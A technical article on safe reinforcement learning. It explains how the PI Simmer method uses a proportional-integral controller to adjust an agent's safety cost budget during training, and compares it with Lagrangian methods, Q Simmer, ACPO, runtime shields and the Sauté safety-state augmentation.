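# Adjusting a Safety Cost Budget During Reinforcement Learning with a Proportional-Integral Controller

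## Background: cost limits in reinforcement learning and the parts of a feedback controller

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error while keeping the harm it does while learning under a limit. The agent incurs a nonnegative safety cost for unsafe behaviour, and the total cost over each attempt at the task must stay within a safety budget, $d$. Engineers usually fix that budget before training. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, proposed changing it during training. Their method, PI Simmer, begins with a budget stricter than the target budget, the limit the finished agent must meet. After each round of training, a proportional-integral (PI) controller, a standard tool of process engineering, computes how far to loosen or tighten the budget for the next round. The idea came from their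 own training runs, in which stricter budgets usually went with smaller bursts of safety cost.

### The constrained problem

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions or probabilities of actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to raise the total reward. An episode is one run of the task from a starting state to a time limit, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that run. An epoch is one round of training in which the agent collects a batch of episodes under its current policy and the learning algorithm then uses the batch to update the policy.

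Suppose a robot must drive to a goal on the far side of a circular hazard zone. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step has a cost of 1 inside the zone and 0 outside it. With a budget of 25, the robot may spend at most 2.5 percent of its time in the zone. These numbers come from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks from Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When the robot reaches a goal, a new one appears elsewhere, so a robot that takes a shortcut through the hazard collects more reward than one that drives around it. In most of the Safety Gym runs that Sootla and colleagues report, an epoch lasted 53,248 steps, or about 53 such episodes.

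The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost function and a limit. For episodes of $T$ steps, with reward $r_t$ and safety cost $c_t$ at step $t$, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

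$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over the random starting layout, the noise in the environment and the policy's random choices. The two averages are written $J_r$ (expected return) and $J_c$ (expected cost). Many papers also give later steps less weight through a discount factor below 1. Ray and colleagues left it out, which conveniently makes $d$ a count of unsafe steps.

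Ray and colleagues give two reasons for setting a cost limit rather than subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. First, nobody can tell before a training run which penalty will produce which level of safety. Too small a penalty yields an unsafe robot, and too large a one may yield a robot that learns nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not address a requirement to be safe throughout training, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy. A limit states that requirement directly, but meeting it can reduce the return. Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks, they compared PPO, a common learning algorithm, with a version that adapts its penalty to meet the limit of 25. On their normalised averages, the constrained version had 2.6 percent of plain PPO's excess over the limit, but only 24 percent of its return.

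### Average limits and probability-one limits

The constraint above limits an average over episodes. A stricter problem requires every episode to stay within the budget, or, in exact terms, requires it with probability one:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t \le d\Big] = 1 .$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies this version for costs that are either 0 or 1, as in the robot example. Here $d$ is the largest number of damaging steps allowed in any single run.

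A policy that keeps the cost of every episode at or below 25 also keeps the average at or below 25, so the strict limit implies the loose one. However, a policy can meet the average limit and still exceed 25 in some episodes. Suppose the robot knows two routes, one around the zone with no cost and one straight through it with 100 unsafe steps. It takes the first route in three out of every four episodes and the second in the other. The average cost is $(0+0+0+100)/4 = 25$, which meets the average limit, but a quarter of all episodes have a cost of four times the budget. If these are the only two routes and the one through the zone earns more reward, this mixture is the best policy that the average limit allows.

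In *Sauté RL* (2022), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues trained agents to balance a double pendulum in a simulation where doing the task well conflicted with staying safe. Two standard methods for limiting average cost learned policies that favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average cost met the limit, but the costs of individual episodes varied widely, and some episodes resembled those of an agent trained with no limit. The environment was deterministic, so randomness in the physics cannot explain the spread.

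An average limit constrains single episodes only loosely. By Markov's inequality, the share of episodes that cost $a$ or more is at most $d/a$. With $d = 25$, at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more, and the two-route robot reaches that bound exactly. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a related inequality to show that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Using this inequality to keep the robot's chance of touching the hazard to at most 5 percent would require an average limit of 0.05 steps per episode instead of 25. An average limit can therefore enforce a probabilistic one if the designer makes it tight enough, but the two problems are not equivalent, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out. Eckel, Zhang and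 Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, also object that a limit on expected cost treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal.

Average limits are still the common choice. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reviews the main families of constrained learning algorithms and notes that all of them constrain an expectation. Wachi and colleagues say average limits are popular because expected cost has the same structure as expected return, which makes the two easy to combine into one objective.

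PI Simmer can work with either kind of limit. For an average limit, Sootla and colleagues give the controller the mean cost of the epoch's episodes, and for a probability-one limit they give it the maximum. They regard the maximum as simpler to estimate, which is true in the sense that a single episode over the limit shows that the policy can violate it. But an epoch without violations is much weaker evidence that the policy meets the limit. If one episode in a hundred breaks the limit, an epoch of 53 episodes will contain no violation about 59 percent of the time ($0.99^{53} \approx 0.59$).

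### The Lagrangian method

Most methods for the average limit build on the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint into a penalty whose size adapts. The learning algorithm maximises $J_r - \lambda (J_c - d)$, where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the weight on safety cost, and after each policy update $k$ it changes the multiplier by the rule

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + K_I\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

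with a small step size $K_I$. If the robot averages 40 unsafe steps against a budget of 25 and $K_I$ is 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.15 and unsafe steps become more expensive. If the robot averages 10, the multiplier falls by the same amount, though never below zero. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that this rule adds up past violations and so amounts to integral control, one of the two kinds of control that make up a PI controller. It also has the typical fault of badly tuned integral control. In one of their runs with a four-legged robot, cost and multiplier kept oscillating a quarter of a cycle apart, and the cost went over the limit again and again. (Their remedy was to put a fuller controller, with proportional and derivative terms, on the multiplier.) Castellano and colleagues make a broader complaint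 about methods of this family: they typically guarantee that the constraint holds only in the long run, with no bound on the number of violations before then.

### Feedback control

A thermostat shows the parts of a feedback controller. The room is the controlled system. The temperature the occupant chooses is the setpoint, or reference, and the thermometer supplies the measurement. The error is the setpoint minus the measurement. The controller uses the error to compute the control input, which here is the heater's power, and the cycle repeats. The simplest thermostats only switch the heater on and off, so the temperature swings around the setpoint, while smoother controllers vary the power.

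Proportional action makes the power a fixed multiple of the error, $u = K_p e$. A large error brings a strong response and a small error a weak one, which sounds sensible but can leave the room permanently too cold. Say it is 0 °C outside, the setpoint is 20 °C, and the room loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the outdoors. Staying at 20 °C takes 2,000 watts. A controller that supplies 400 watts per degree of error settles at the temperature $y$ where heat in equals heat out:

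$$400\,(20 - y) = 100\,y \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = 16 .$$

The room settles at 16 °C, four degrees short of the 20 °C setpoint. It can't reach the setpoint because the error would then be zero, the heater would be off and the room would cool. A higher gain narrows the gap without closing it. For example, a gain of 900 watts per degree brings the room to 18 °C. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) simulate a standard test process whose setpoint jumps by 1. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, but the response oscillates more as the gain rises, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable.

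Integral action closes the gap. It adds a second term, a fixed multiple of the sum of all past errors. For a controller that acts at discrete moments $k$, the two together give

$$u_k = K_p\, e_k + K_i \sum_{i=0}^{k} e_i .$$

As long as the room is too cold, the sum keeps growing, and the heater's power grows with it. Once the room reaches 20 °C, the proportional term is zero, but the sum keeps its accumulated value, which yields 2,000 watts. Åström and Murray prove the general result that if the control input and the error both settle at constant values, the error must be zero. A constant nonzero error would make the sum grow without bound, so the control input could not have settled. The proof does not assume that the system is linear or that its behaviour stays the same over time.

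It assumes that the system settles, but integral action can itself prevent that. If the gain $K_i$ is too large, the temperature overshoots and oscillates. The sum can also keep growing after the heater has reached full power, a fault called windup.

A third, derivative term would react to the trend of the error, but it amplifies measurement noise, so many engineers omit it. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong in which 94.4 percent of the controllers were PI controllers and 3.7 percent used all three terms.

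### Training as a controlled system

PI Simmer puts the learning agent in the place of the room.

| Part of the loop | Thermostat | PI Simmer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled system | The room | The agent in training, with its learning algorithm and environment |
| Measurement | Room temperature | Safety cost over the epoch (mean or maximum) |
| Setpoint | Chosen temperature | Reference value for the epoch |
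| Error | Setpoint minus temperature | Reference value minus measured cost |
| Control input | Heater power | Safety budget for the next epoch |

The reference value comes from a reference schedule, a planned sequence of budgets that rises to the target. A schedule for the robot might go from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Sootla and colleagues raised the budget this way on Safety Gym, but they followed a fixed schedule with no PI controller to adjust it. If the reference is 15 and the robot averaged 12 unsafe steps per episode, the error is +3 and the controller should loosen the budget. If the robot averaged 22, the error is −7 and the controller should tighten it.

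In the Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues, the budget is the setpoint, and the multiplier is the control input that pushes the cost towards it. PI Simmer instead uses the budget as the control input. When the agent learns by a Lagrangian method, both control loops can run at once, one inside the other.

An agent is also harder to control than a room. More heater power always produces more heat, but a higher budget only permits more cost. A robot that has found a good route with 5 unsafe steps may not take more when its budget rises from 20 to 25, and as long as it doesn't, the controller has little effect on the measured cost. The agent's response to a budget also changes as it learns. PI Simmer trains the agent for only one epoch at each setting before measuring again, so the measured cost still depends a good deal on earlier budgets.

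Unlike the thermostat's controller, which outputs the heater power itself, PI Simmer's controller outputs a change $u_k$, capped in size, which it adds to the current budget: $d_{k+1} = d_k + u_k$. The budget is thus already a running sum of the controller's outputs. Stanford University's lecture slides *Integral action* explain that some systems have integration built in, such as a motor whose shaft angle accumulates under a steady voltage, and that their control loops have integral action automatically. Even with proportional action alone, PI Simmer's budget would come to rest only at zero error, unless a limit stopped it first. The textbook argument that proportional control cannot bring the error to zero, which Sootla and colleagues use to justify their integral term, therefore does not hold for a controller of this form. Their other description of the term, as a kind of momentum that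 builds up when past errors have been large, fits it better.

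## Deciding whether to move the budget, and by what rule

A changing budget needs a schedule or a rule, and usually more training than a fixed one. The main argument for using one is that it can make the agent safer while it is still learning.

### The case for starting strict

A new agent acts almost at random, so its first epochs often bring a burst of safety cost. This burst was usually smaller under stricter budgets, and Sootla and colleagues hypothesise that this is because the policy quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe when the budget is low. If so, a designer can set a low budget at the start of training and raise it once the agent has learned to avoid those actions.

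This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it is plausible for Sauté PPO, the algorithm Sootla and colleagues used for probability-one limits. Sauté PPO replaces the agent's reward with a penalty at every step after the budget runs out. In the hazard-zone example, the first penalty comes at the 26th unsafe step of an episode under a budget of 25, and at the 11th under a budget of 10. An untrained robot therefore gets more penalties per episode under the lower budget, which gives it more to learn from.

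There is also some theory behind the idea. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, study small problems with finitely many states. Their algorithm holds the agent to a limit stricter than the real one by a safety margin $\epsilon_t$, which shrinks from episode to episode. The agent's estimates of its environment are worst at the start, so a buffer is worth most then. In simplified form, their bounds for episode $t$ are

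$$\text{violation}_t \le \max(0,\; a_t - \epsilon_t), \qquad \text{lost reward}_t \le b_t + \frac{H}{\Xi}\,\epsilon_t .$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are learning errors that shrink as data accumulate, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\Xi$ is the amount by which some policy can stay below the real limit. A larger margin lowers the first bound and raises the second. Zuo and colleagues make the margin proportional to $t^{-1/6}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, to match the slowest-shrinking part of the error. The total violation over $T$ episodes then stays nearly constant as $T$ grows, even without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones, but the total loss of reward can grow as $T^{5/6}$.

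The proof supports starting strict and loosening later better than it supports any particular schedule. A margin proportional to $t^{-1/6}$ halves only when the number of episodes grows 64-fold. Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by $10^{-5}$ in their experiments, which used random problems with 20 states and five-step episodes, because the theoretical value was too conservative. The margin was also not enough by itself, because severe oscillations returned when they removed the regularisation terms that damp the learning updates.

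### Two levels of decision

Sootla and colleagues treat the choice of budget as a second decision problem on top of the agent's own. Let $C_k$ be the measured cost in epoch $k$. The outer problem is to choose the budget changes $u_k$ that solve

$$\min_{u_0, u_1, \dots}\; \sum_k \max\big(0,\; C_k - d^{\text{target}}\big), \qquad u_k \in [-\delta d,\; \delta d],$$

$$d_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(d_k + u_k,\; d^{\text{start}},\; d^{\text{target}}\big), \qquad d_0 = d^{\text{start}} .$$

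The budget can change by at most $\delta d$ in one epoch, and the clip function keeps it between its starting value and the target. Between changes, the agent works for one epoch on the usual inner problem of maximising the return while keeping the cost within $d_k$.

The two problems use different safety limits. Suppose the training budget is 15 and the target is 25. An epoch with a cost of 22 exceeds the training budget but adds nothing to the outer sum, while an epoch with a cost of 40 adds 15, the amount by which it exceeds the target.

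The outer problem is hard to solve exactly because the outer decision-maker observes the cost but not the state of the policy network, and the same budget change can have different effects early and late in training. Sootla and colleagues use heuristics instead.

The outer objective also contains no reward. If lower budgets cause fewer violations, its best solution is to keep the budget at $d^{\text{start}}$ always, and the agent never learns to use the full target budget. In practice, the reference schedule, which the designer has to supply, pushes the budget up. *Bi-Level Online Provisioning and Scheduling with Switching Costs and Cross-Level Constraints* (2026) instead has the lower level learn under a given budget and pass its Lagrange multiplier to the upper level. The multiplier estimates how much one more unit of budget would improve the lower level's objective, so the upper level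 can account for that gain when it updates the budget.

### When a strict budget is too strict

PI Simmer assumes that the agent can solve the task at every budget in the schedule. Several recent experiments suggest that this assumption often fails for the strictest budgets. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) trained Sauté PPO with budgets of 5 and 25 on 22 simulated tasks. With the budget of 5, Sauté PPO stayed within budget in five of the six tasks that restrict a robot's speed and in none of the 16 navigation tasks.

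Even so, the lower budget reduced the mean cost in all 22. A budget the agent cannot meet can therefore still make it safer, but it is a poor reference for a controller. If the reference is 5 and the agent cannot get its cost below 15, the error stays at or below −10, and the controller keeps lowering the budget, which makes it even harder to meet.

A strict budget can also stop the agent from learning the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports results for four methods trained with a budget of 20 on every task. The best return was 24.26 on the Goal task but only 1.90 on Push and 2.62 on Button, where the robot has to push a box or press the right button. However, Sootla and colleagues started with a budget of 10 on the Push and Button tasks of the older Safety Gym suite, and their point robot still learned both by the time the budget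 reached 25. Whether a budget is workable depends on the task, the learning algorithm and the length of training.

Raising the budget may not improve performance. *OmniPiano* (2026), a set of piano-playing tasks for simulated robot hands, includes a comparison of four cost limits from 4.32 to 144. The CPO algorithm played less accurately under the two strictest limits, while CUP played least accurately under the loosest. Both still exceeded the strictest limit after five million steps. A trial run at the lowest planned budget would reveal such problems before a controller starts adjusting the budget.

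### What a strict start costs, and what it leaves unsolved

Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more data, because the agent in effect learns a series of safe policies. Their Safety Gym schedule kept each budget for 200 epochs, or about 10.6 million steps. The agent therefore trained for about 32 million steps at budgets of 10, 15 and 20 before it reached the target of 25.

They also found little need for PI Simmer or Q Simmer, their other adaptive rule, when the limit applied only to average cost. On a pendulum task, an agent that could observe its remaining budget kept its mean cost almost entirely within the limit without scheduling. The case for a controller is therefore stronger when every episode must stay within the budget.

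A smaller initial burst remains in either case, because the agent has no model of its environment and must visit unsafe states to learn that they are unsafe. Sootla and colleagues see no way to avoid this without further assumptions.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) give a program called the teacher a library of interventions. Each intervention moves the learning agent, called the student, to a safe state when the student enters a danger zone. The teacher doesn't need to know the student's reward or the environment's dynamics, but the method assumes that a designer has supplied interventions that work.

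The teacher decides the order of the interventions and when to switch. It switches to the next intervention when the student's return is above one threshold and its rate of violations is below another. It tunes the order and the thresholds over successive students with Bayesian optimisation, a search method for cases where each trial takes a lot of time or computation.

On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, students with the tuned curriculum failed 1.6 times on average during training, while students without interventions failed 1,228.8 times. Their final returns were close, at 233.8 and 236.3. The interventions prevented most of the training failures, and switching between them improved the final policy. Students who trained under a single "narrow" intervention failed once on average during training but in 30 percent of test episodes, compared with 10.5 percent of test episodes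 for students with the tuned curriculum.

PI Simmer does not need a library of ways to rescue the agent or earlier students to practise on, so it suits a new task that the designer knows little about. But it acts only after an epoch ends, so it cannot rescue an agent in the middle of a mistake.

### The case for starting loose

Other researchers begin with a generous budget and tighten it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that a full-strength constraint makes early exploration inefficient. *Safety Modulation* (2025) gives two more specific reasons. The network that predicts future cost is inaccurate at first, so the algorithm may penalise safe actions. The agent may also settle in a safe region too early and never find the better policies outside it.

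*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) addresses the second concern with a rule. Among the budgets that still give the agent enough learning signal, it picks the one closest to the target. An agent that cannot yet earn any reward gets the loosest budget, and the budget moves toward the target as the agent improves.

Much of the disagreement comes from different aims. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) requires only the final policy to meet the cost limit and allows violations during training. This is reasonable in a simulator, where a collision damages nothing, but for a physical robot the early violations may matter most.

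Sources also disagree about what causes the early burst. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) attributes early cost spikes to the large gap between an untrained policy's cost and the limit. Its remedy is a reference that starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. If this explanation is right, a stricter starting budget should make the spikes worse, because it widens the gap.

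The two accounts could hold for different algorithms. In a Lagrangian method, a large gap drives the multiplier up quickly, and the multiplier can then overshoot. Sauté PPO uses a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier. But this difference cannot be the whole explanation, because Sootla and colleagues also lowered the total cost of training with a strict-first schedule on a Lagrangian method that used a PID controller to damp its multiplier. A direct test would run both starting points on the same algorithm, with and without that damping.

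### Fixed schedules and Q Simmer

The simplest rule is a fixed schedule, such as the staircase from 10 to 25 on Safety Gym. It adds almost no code and has no gains to tune. A schedule can also run downwards. *Safety Modulation* uses a straight line from $\eta d$ to $d$ over the first $e_{\max}$ epochs:

$$d_k = \Big(\eta - (\eta - 1)\,\frac{\min(e_{\max},\, k)}{e_{\max}}\Big)\, d, \qquad \eta > 1 .$$

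With $d = 25$, $\eta = 2$ and $e_{\max} = 100$, the budget starts at 50, falls to 37.5 after 50 epochs and stays at 25 from epoch 100.

A fixed schedule raises or lowers the budget regardless of how the agent is doing. A budget due to rise from 15 to 20 unsafe steps will rise even if the robot still averages 40. PI Simmer keeps the schedule as a reference but moves the budget away from it in response to the measured cost. The designer still has to choose when the reference rises.

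Q Simmer removes that choice. The designer lists the budget levels, for example 10, 15, 20 and 25, and a small learning algorithm decides when to move between them. After each epoch it can go down one level, stay or go up one. It learns from rewards that Sootla and colleagues set by hand, according to how the measured cost compares with the current level:

| Measured cost | Lower the budget | Keep it | Raise it |
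|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe: above the level by the threshold or more | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Borderline: within the threshold of the level | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Very safe: below the level by the threshold or more | −1 | +1 | +2 |

On the pendulum task the threshold was 1. At level 15, a cost of 22 would count as unsafe, 15.4 as borderline and 12 as very safe.

The algorithm is Q-learning, which stores a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ at each budget level $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving at level $s'$, it applies the update

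$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-l)\,Q(s,a) + l\,\big(r + \max_b Q(s',b)\big),$$

with a learning rate $l$ of 0.05. It takes the action with the highest stored value 95 percent of the time and a random action otherwise. The random actions keep it trying alternatives, but they can also raise the budget straight after a violation.

The stored values depend on the budget level, not on whether the last epoch was safe. A violation can therefore change the next action only by changing a stored value, and one update moves that value a twentieth of the way to its new estimate. A PI controller with light smoothing can respond in the next epoch. PI Simmer did better in the pendulum runs, though Sootla and colleagues point out that it had more prior information.

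The reward table already implies a sensible action for each case: lower the budget when the agent is unsafe and raise it when the agent is very safe. A designer could apply those actions directly, without learning. Comparing Q Simmer with this baseline would show how much the learned values add.

### Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization

The method of Ma and colleagues, ACPO, needs no schedule. It starts with a budget above the target and alternates between two stages:

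$$g_k = \max_\pi J_r(\pi)\ \text{ subject to }\ J_c(\pi) \le d_k, \qquad d_{k+1} = \min_\pi J_c(\pi)\ \text{ subject to }\ J_r(\pi) \ge g_k .$$

In the reward stage, the agent maximizes its return within the current budget, and that return becomes a floor, $g_k$. In the cost stage, it minimizes its cost while keeping its return at or above that floor, and the resulting cost becomes the next budget. In practice, each stage lasts a limited number of updates, 10 for reward and 5 for cost on the robot navigation tasks.

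ACPO uses feedback control only when the alternation settles at a cost far from the target. It then changes the budget by $\Delta d = k_p\,(d^{\text{target}} - d^{\text{old}})$, where $d^{\text{old}}$ is the cost at which the alternation settled. With $k_p = 0.5$ and a target of 25, a policy that settles at 35 gets a new budget of 30. The algorithm then searches for the nearest policy that meets the new budget and starts alternating again. PI Simmer, by contrast, applies its proportional term after every epoch.

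Ma and colleagues tested ACPO on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five random seeds per task. The table gives mean return, then mean cost. IPO, an interior-point method, adds a penalty that grows steeply as cost nears the limit. ACPO uses IPO to solve both of its stages.

| Task | ACPO | IPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 26.50 / 26.90 | 25.52 / 27.51 | 19.79 / 27.69 | 20.68 / 21.02 |
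| CarCircle1 | 14.01 / 24.30 | 13.94 / 26.75 | 13.81 / 35.06 | 13.11 / 151.56 |
| PointGoal1 | 22.41 / 26.72 | 20.80 / 27.88 | 17.21 / 26.43 | 23.26 / 33.52 |
| PointCircle1 | 27.08 / 1.12 | 31.51 / 6.24 | 32.69 / 12.88 | 24.78 / 91.98 |

ACPO had the highest return on both car tasks, although its lead over IPO was small. Its mean cost exceeded the limit of 25 on both Goal tasks. Ma and colleagues judge cost by its closeness to the limit, so they count ACPO's 26.90 as better than PPO-Lagrangian's 21.02, even though only PPO-Lagrangian meets the constraint. On PointCircle1, ACPO used hardly any of its budget and had a lower return than CPO. The proportional step is meant to correct this overcaution. Ma and colleagues suggest that the task is too simple to benefit much from extra exploration.

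A test with a simulated four-legged robot shows more clearly what adaptation adds. All the methods met the limits, and ACPO's normalised reward was 0.93, compared with 0.85 for IPO at a constant budget. Starting with a loose budget was of little use on this task without the alternating stages. IPO with a predefined schedule from loose to tight reached 0.86, within the variation between runs of the constant-budget result. Its reward was high under the loose budget but dropped as the budget tightened, while ACPO's reward floor helped to prevent such a drop.

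Ma and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the reward can fall from one round to the next. But with their navigation settings, the bound allows a fall of nearly 30,000 times the largest expected one-step advantage of a new policy over its predecessor, so the experiments are much better evidence for the method than the bound is.

### Rationing the budget within an episode

All these rules set a budget for whole episodes. A separate group of methods controls how the agent spends its budget during an episode. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes the Constraint Projection Safety Shield, a program that checks every action before the agent takes it. If $B$ is the episode's budget and $C_t$ the cost so far, the most that the next action may cost is

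$$\tau_t = g_t\,\frac{B - C_t}{T - t}, \qquad 0 < g_t \le 1 .$$

The fraction divides the remaining budget equally among the remaining steps, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The factor $g_t$ tightens the threshold in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If an action's predicted cost exceeds the threshold, the shield substitutes a safer action. The episode's total cost cannot exceed $B$ as long as the shield predicts costs correctly and always has an acceptable substitute.

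Equal shares work well for costs that vary in degree, such as Tomashevskiy's measure of closeness to other vehicles, but badly for the hazard-zone robot, whose unsafe steps each cost 1. With a budget of 25 for 1,000 steps, the first threshold is at most 0.025, and the shield would block every unsafe step until roughly the last 25 steps of the episode.

In four simulated driving environments, the shield cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The baseline was the same policy without a shield, so the result does not show how much of the reduction came from the budget-based thresholds and how much came from checking actions at all.

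Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use a less rigid test. They permit an action if the lowest expected cost of the rest of the episode, including that action, fits within the remaining budget. The hazard-zone robot could then use its 25 unsafe steps on one shortcut, provided it could finish the episode without another unsafe step. They note that tracking the exact remaining budget works in deterministic environments but not in random ones. After an unlucky transition, even the safest continuation may have an expected cost above the remaining budget, and the test then permits no action, so they track a different quantity in random environments.

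Information about the remaining budget can also help during training. *RBGA* (2026) trains robot hands first on recorded data and then through practice. The agent met its cost limit earlier, with no loss of reward, when the algorithm took the remaining budget into account.

PI Simmer could set $B$ for the next epoch while the shield rations it among the steps. But the shield would lower the cost that the controller measures, so the controller might loosen the budget for a policy that is safe only while the shield is on.

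## Preparing the agent to respond to a changing budget

A controller can change the budget after every epoch, but an ordinary policy network doesn't take the budget as an input. Its inputs describe the robot and its surroundings, and they are the same whether the budget is 10 or 25. A new budget changes the penalties during training, but the robot drives differently only as those penalties gradually change the network's weights. Sootla and colleagues therefore give the policy one extra input, the safety state $z$, which measures how much of the budget remains in the current episode.

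### Two routes that cross

In one example, a robot must cross a hazard zone to reach a goal. Two routes each stay within the budget, and they intersect partway. A robot that starts on one route and switches to the other at the intersection can exceed the budget.

Suppose the budget is 25 and the robot reaches the crossing after either 20 or 5 unsafe steps. From there, a short exit takes 5 more unsafe steps, and a long exit, which earns more reward, takes 20. The total cost of the episode is then:

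| Unsafe steps before the crossing | Short exit | Long exit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 |

A policy that observes only position and speed cannot distinguish the two arrivals. If it always takes the short exit, every episode stays within budget, but the robot leaves 15 units unused whenever it arrives with 5 spent. If it always takes the long exit, some episodes cost 40. A policy that also observes $z$ can take the short exit when 5 units remain and the long one when 20 remain, so every episode costs exactly 25.

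The argument is weaker for an average limit. Suppose both arrivals are equally common and the robot tosses a coin at the crossing. The four totals in the table are then equally likely, and their mean is 25. The robot meets the average limit without $z$ and takes the long exit as often as the better-informed policy. In CMDPs generally, average return and average cost depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state at each time step, and a randomised policy that knows the state and the time can reproduce those frequencies.

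Sootla and colleagues argue that the optimal policy must depend on $z$. This is true when the cost limit must hold with probability one, but when the limit applies only to the average cost, the optimal policy doesn't have to depend on $z$. Including $z$ may still make a good policy easier to learn, and it can narrow the spread of costs between episodes. In the coin-toss example, one episode in four has a cost of 40.

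### Defining the safety state

The safety state starts at the budget and changes after every step:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma} .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor for cost, which is above 0 and at most 1. With $\gamma = 1$, $z$ is the budget minus the cost so far. With a smaller $\gamma$, dividing by $\gamma$ keeps the update rule the same at every step, so the next $z$ depends only on the current $z$ and the current cost. Brahmanage and Kumar divide by $\gamma$ for the same reason in their method for learning from recorded data.

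To see what the final value means, multiply both sides of the update by $\gamma^{t+1}$ and rearrange:

$$\gamma^{t+1} z_{t+1} - \gamma^{t} z_t = -\gamma^{t} c_t .$$

Adding these equations for all steps from 0 to $T-1$ cancels every intermediate value of $z$ and leaves

$$\gamma^{T} z_T = d - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} c_t .$$

Since $\gamma^T$ is positive, $z_T$ is nonnegative exactly when the discounted cost of the episode is at most $d$. Costs are never negative, so once $z$ falls below zero, it stays negative. So if $z$ is negative in the middle of an episode, the agent has already broken the limit.

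The table follows a five-step episode with a budget of 2, first without discounting and then with $\gamma = 0.8$.

| Step | Cost | $z$ after the step, $\gamma = 1$ | $z$ after the step, $\gamma = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.24 |

The episode costs 3 in total, so without discounting $z$ ends one unit below zero. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the discounted cost is $1 + 0.512 + 0.410 = 1.92$, so the same episode meets the limit. This discounting makes the remaining budget grow by a quarter at every safe step. A designer who wants to limit the plain number of unsafe steps should keep $\gamma$ at or very near 1. Sootla and colleagues set it to 1 for their own method in the *Sauté RL* experiments.

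### Probability-one limits: replacing the reward

Sauté RL, the general method behind Sauté PPO, uses $z$ to decide when the penalty $\Delta$ replaces the reward:

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0, \\ -\Delta & \text{if } z_t < 0 . \end{cases}$$

This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, which standard learning algorithms can solve without modification. Sootla and colleagues implemented the change as a wrapper, a layer of code around the environment, and used it with three common algorithms (PPO, TRPO and SAC) and two methods that learn a model of the environment. OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, updates $z$ before it computes the reward, so the penalty already applies to the step that exceeds the budget. Its code also penalises a $z$ of exactly zero, so an agent cannot use up its whole budget without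 a penalty.

The guarantee comes from an infinite penalty. Any policy with a positive probability of exceeding the limit would have an expected return of minus infinity, so an optimal policy with a finite expected return must meet the limit with probability one. Training needs a finite penalty, and Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows, under fairly mild conditions such as bounded task costs. But with any finite penalty, breaking the limit can still increase a policy's expected return if it earns enough reward.

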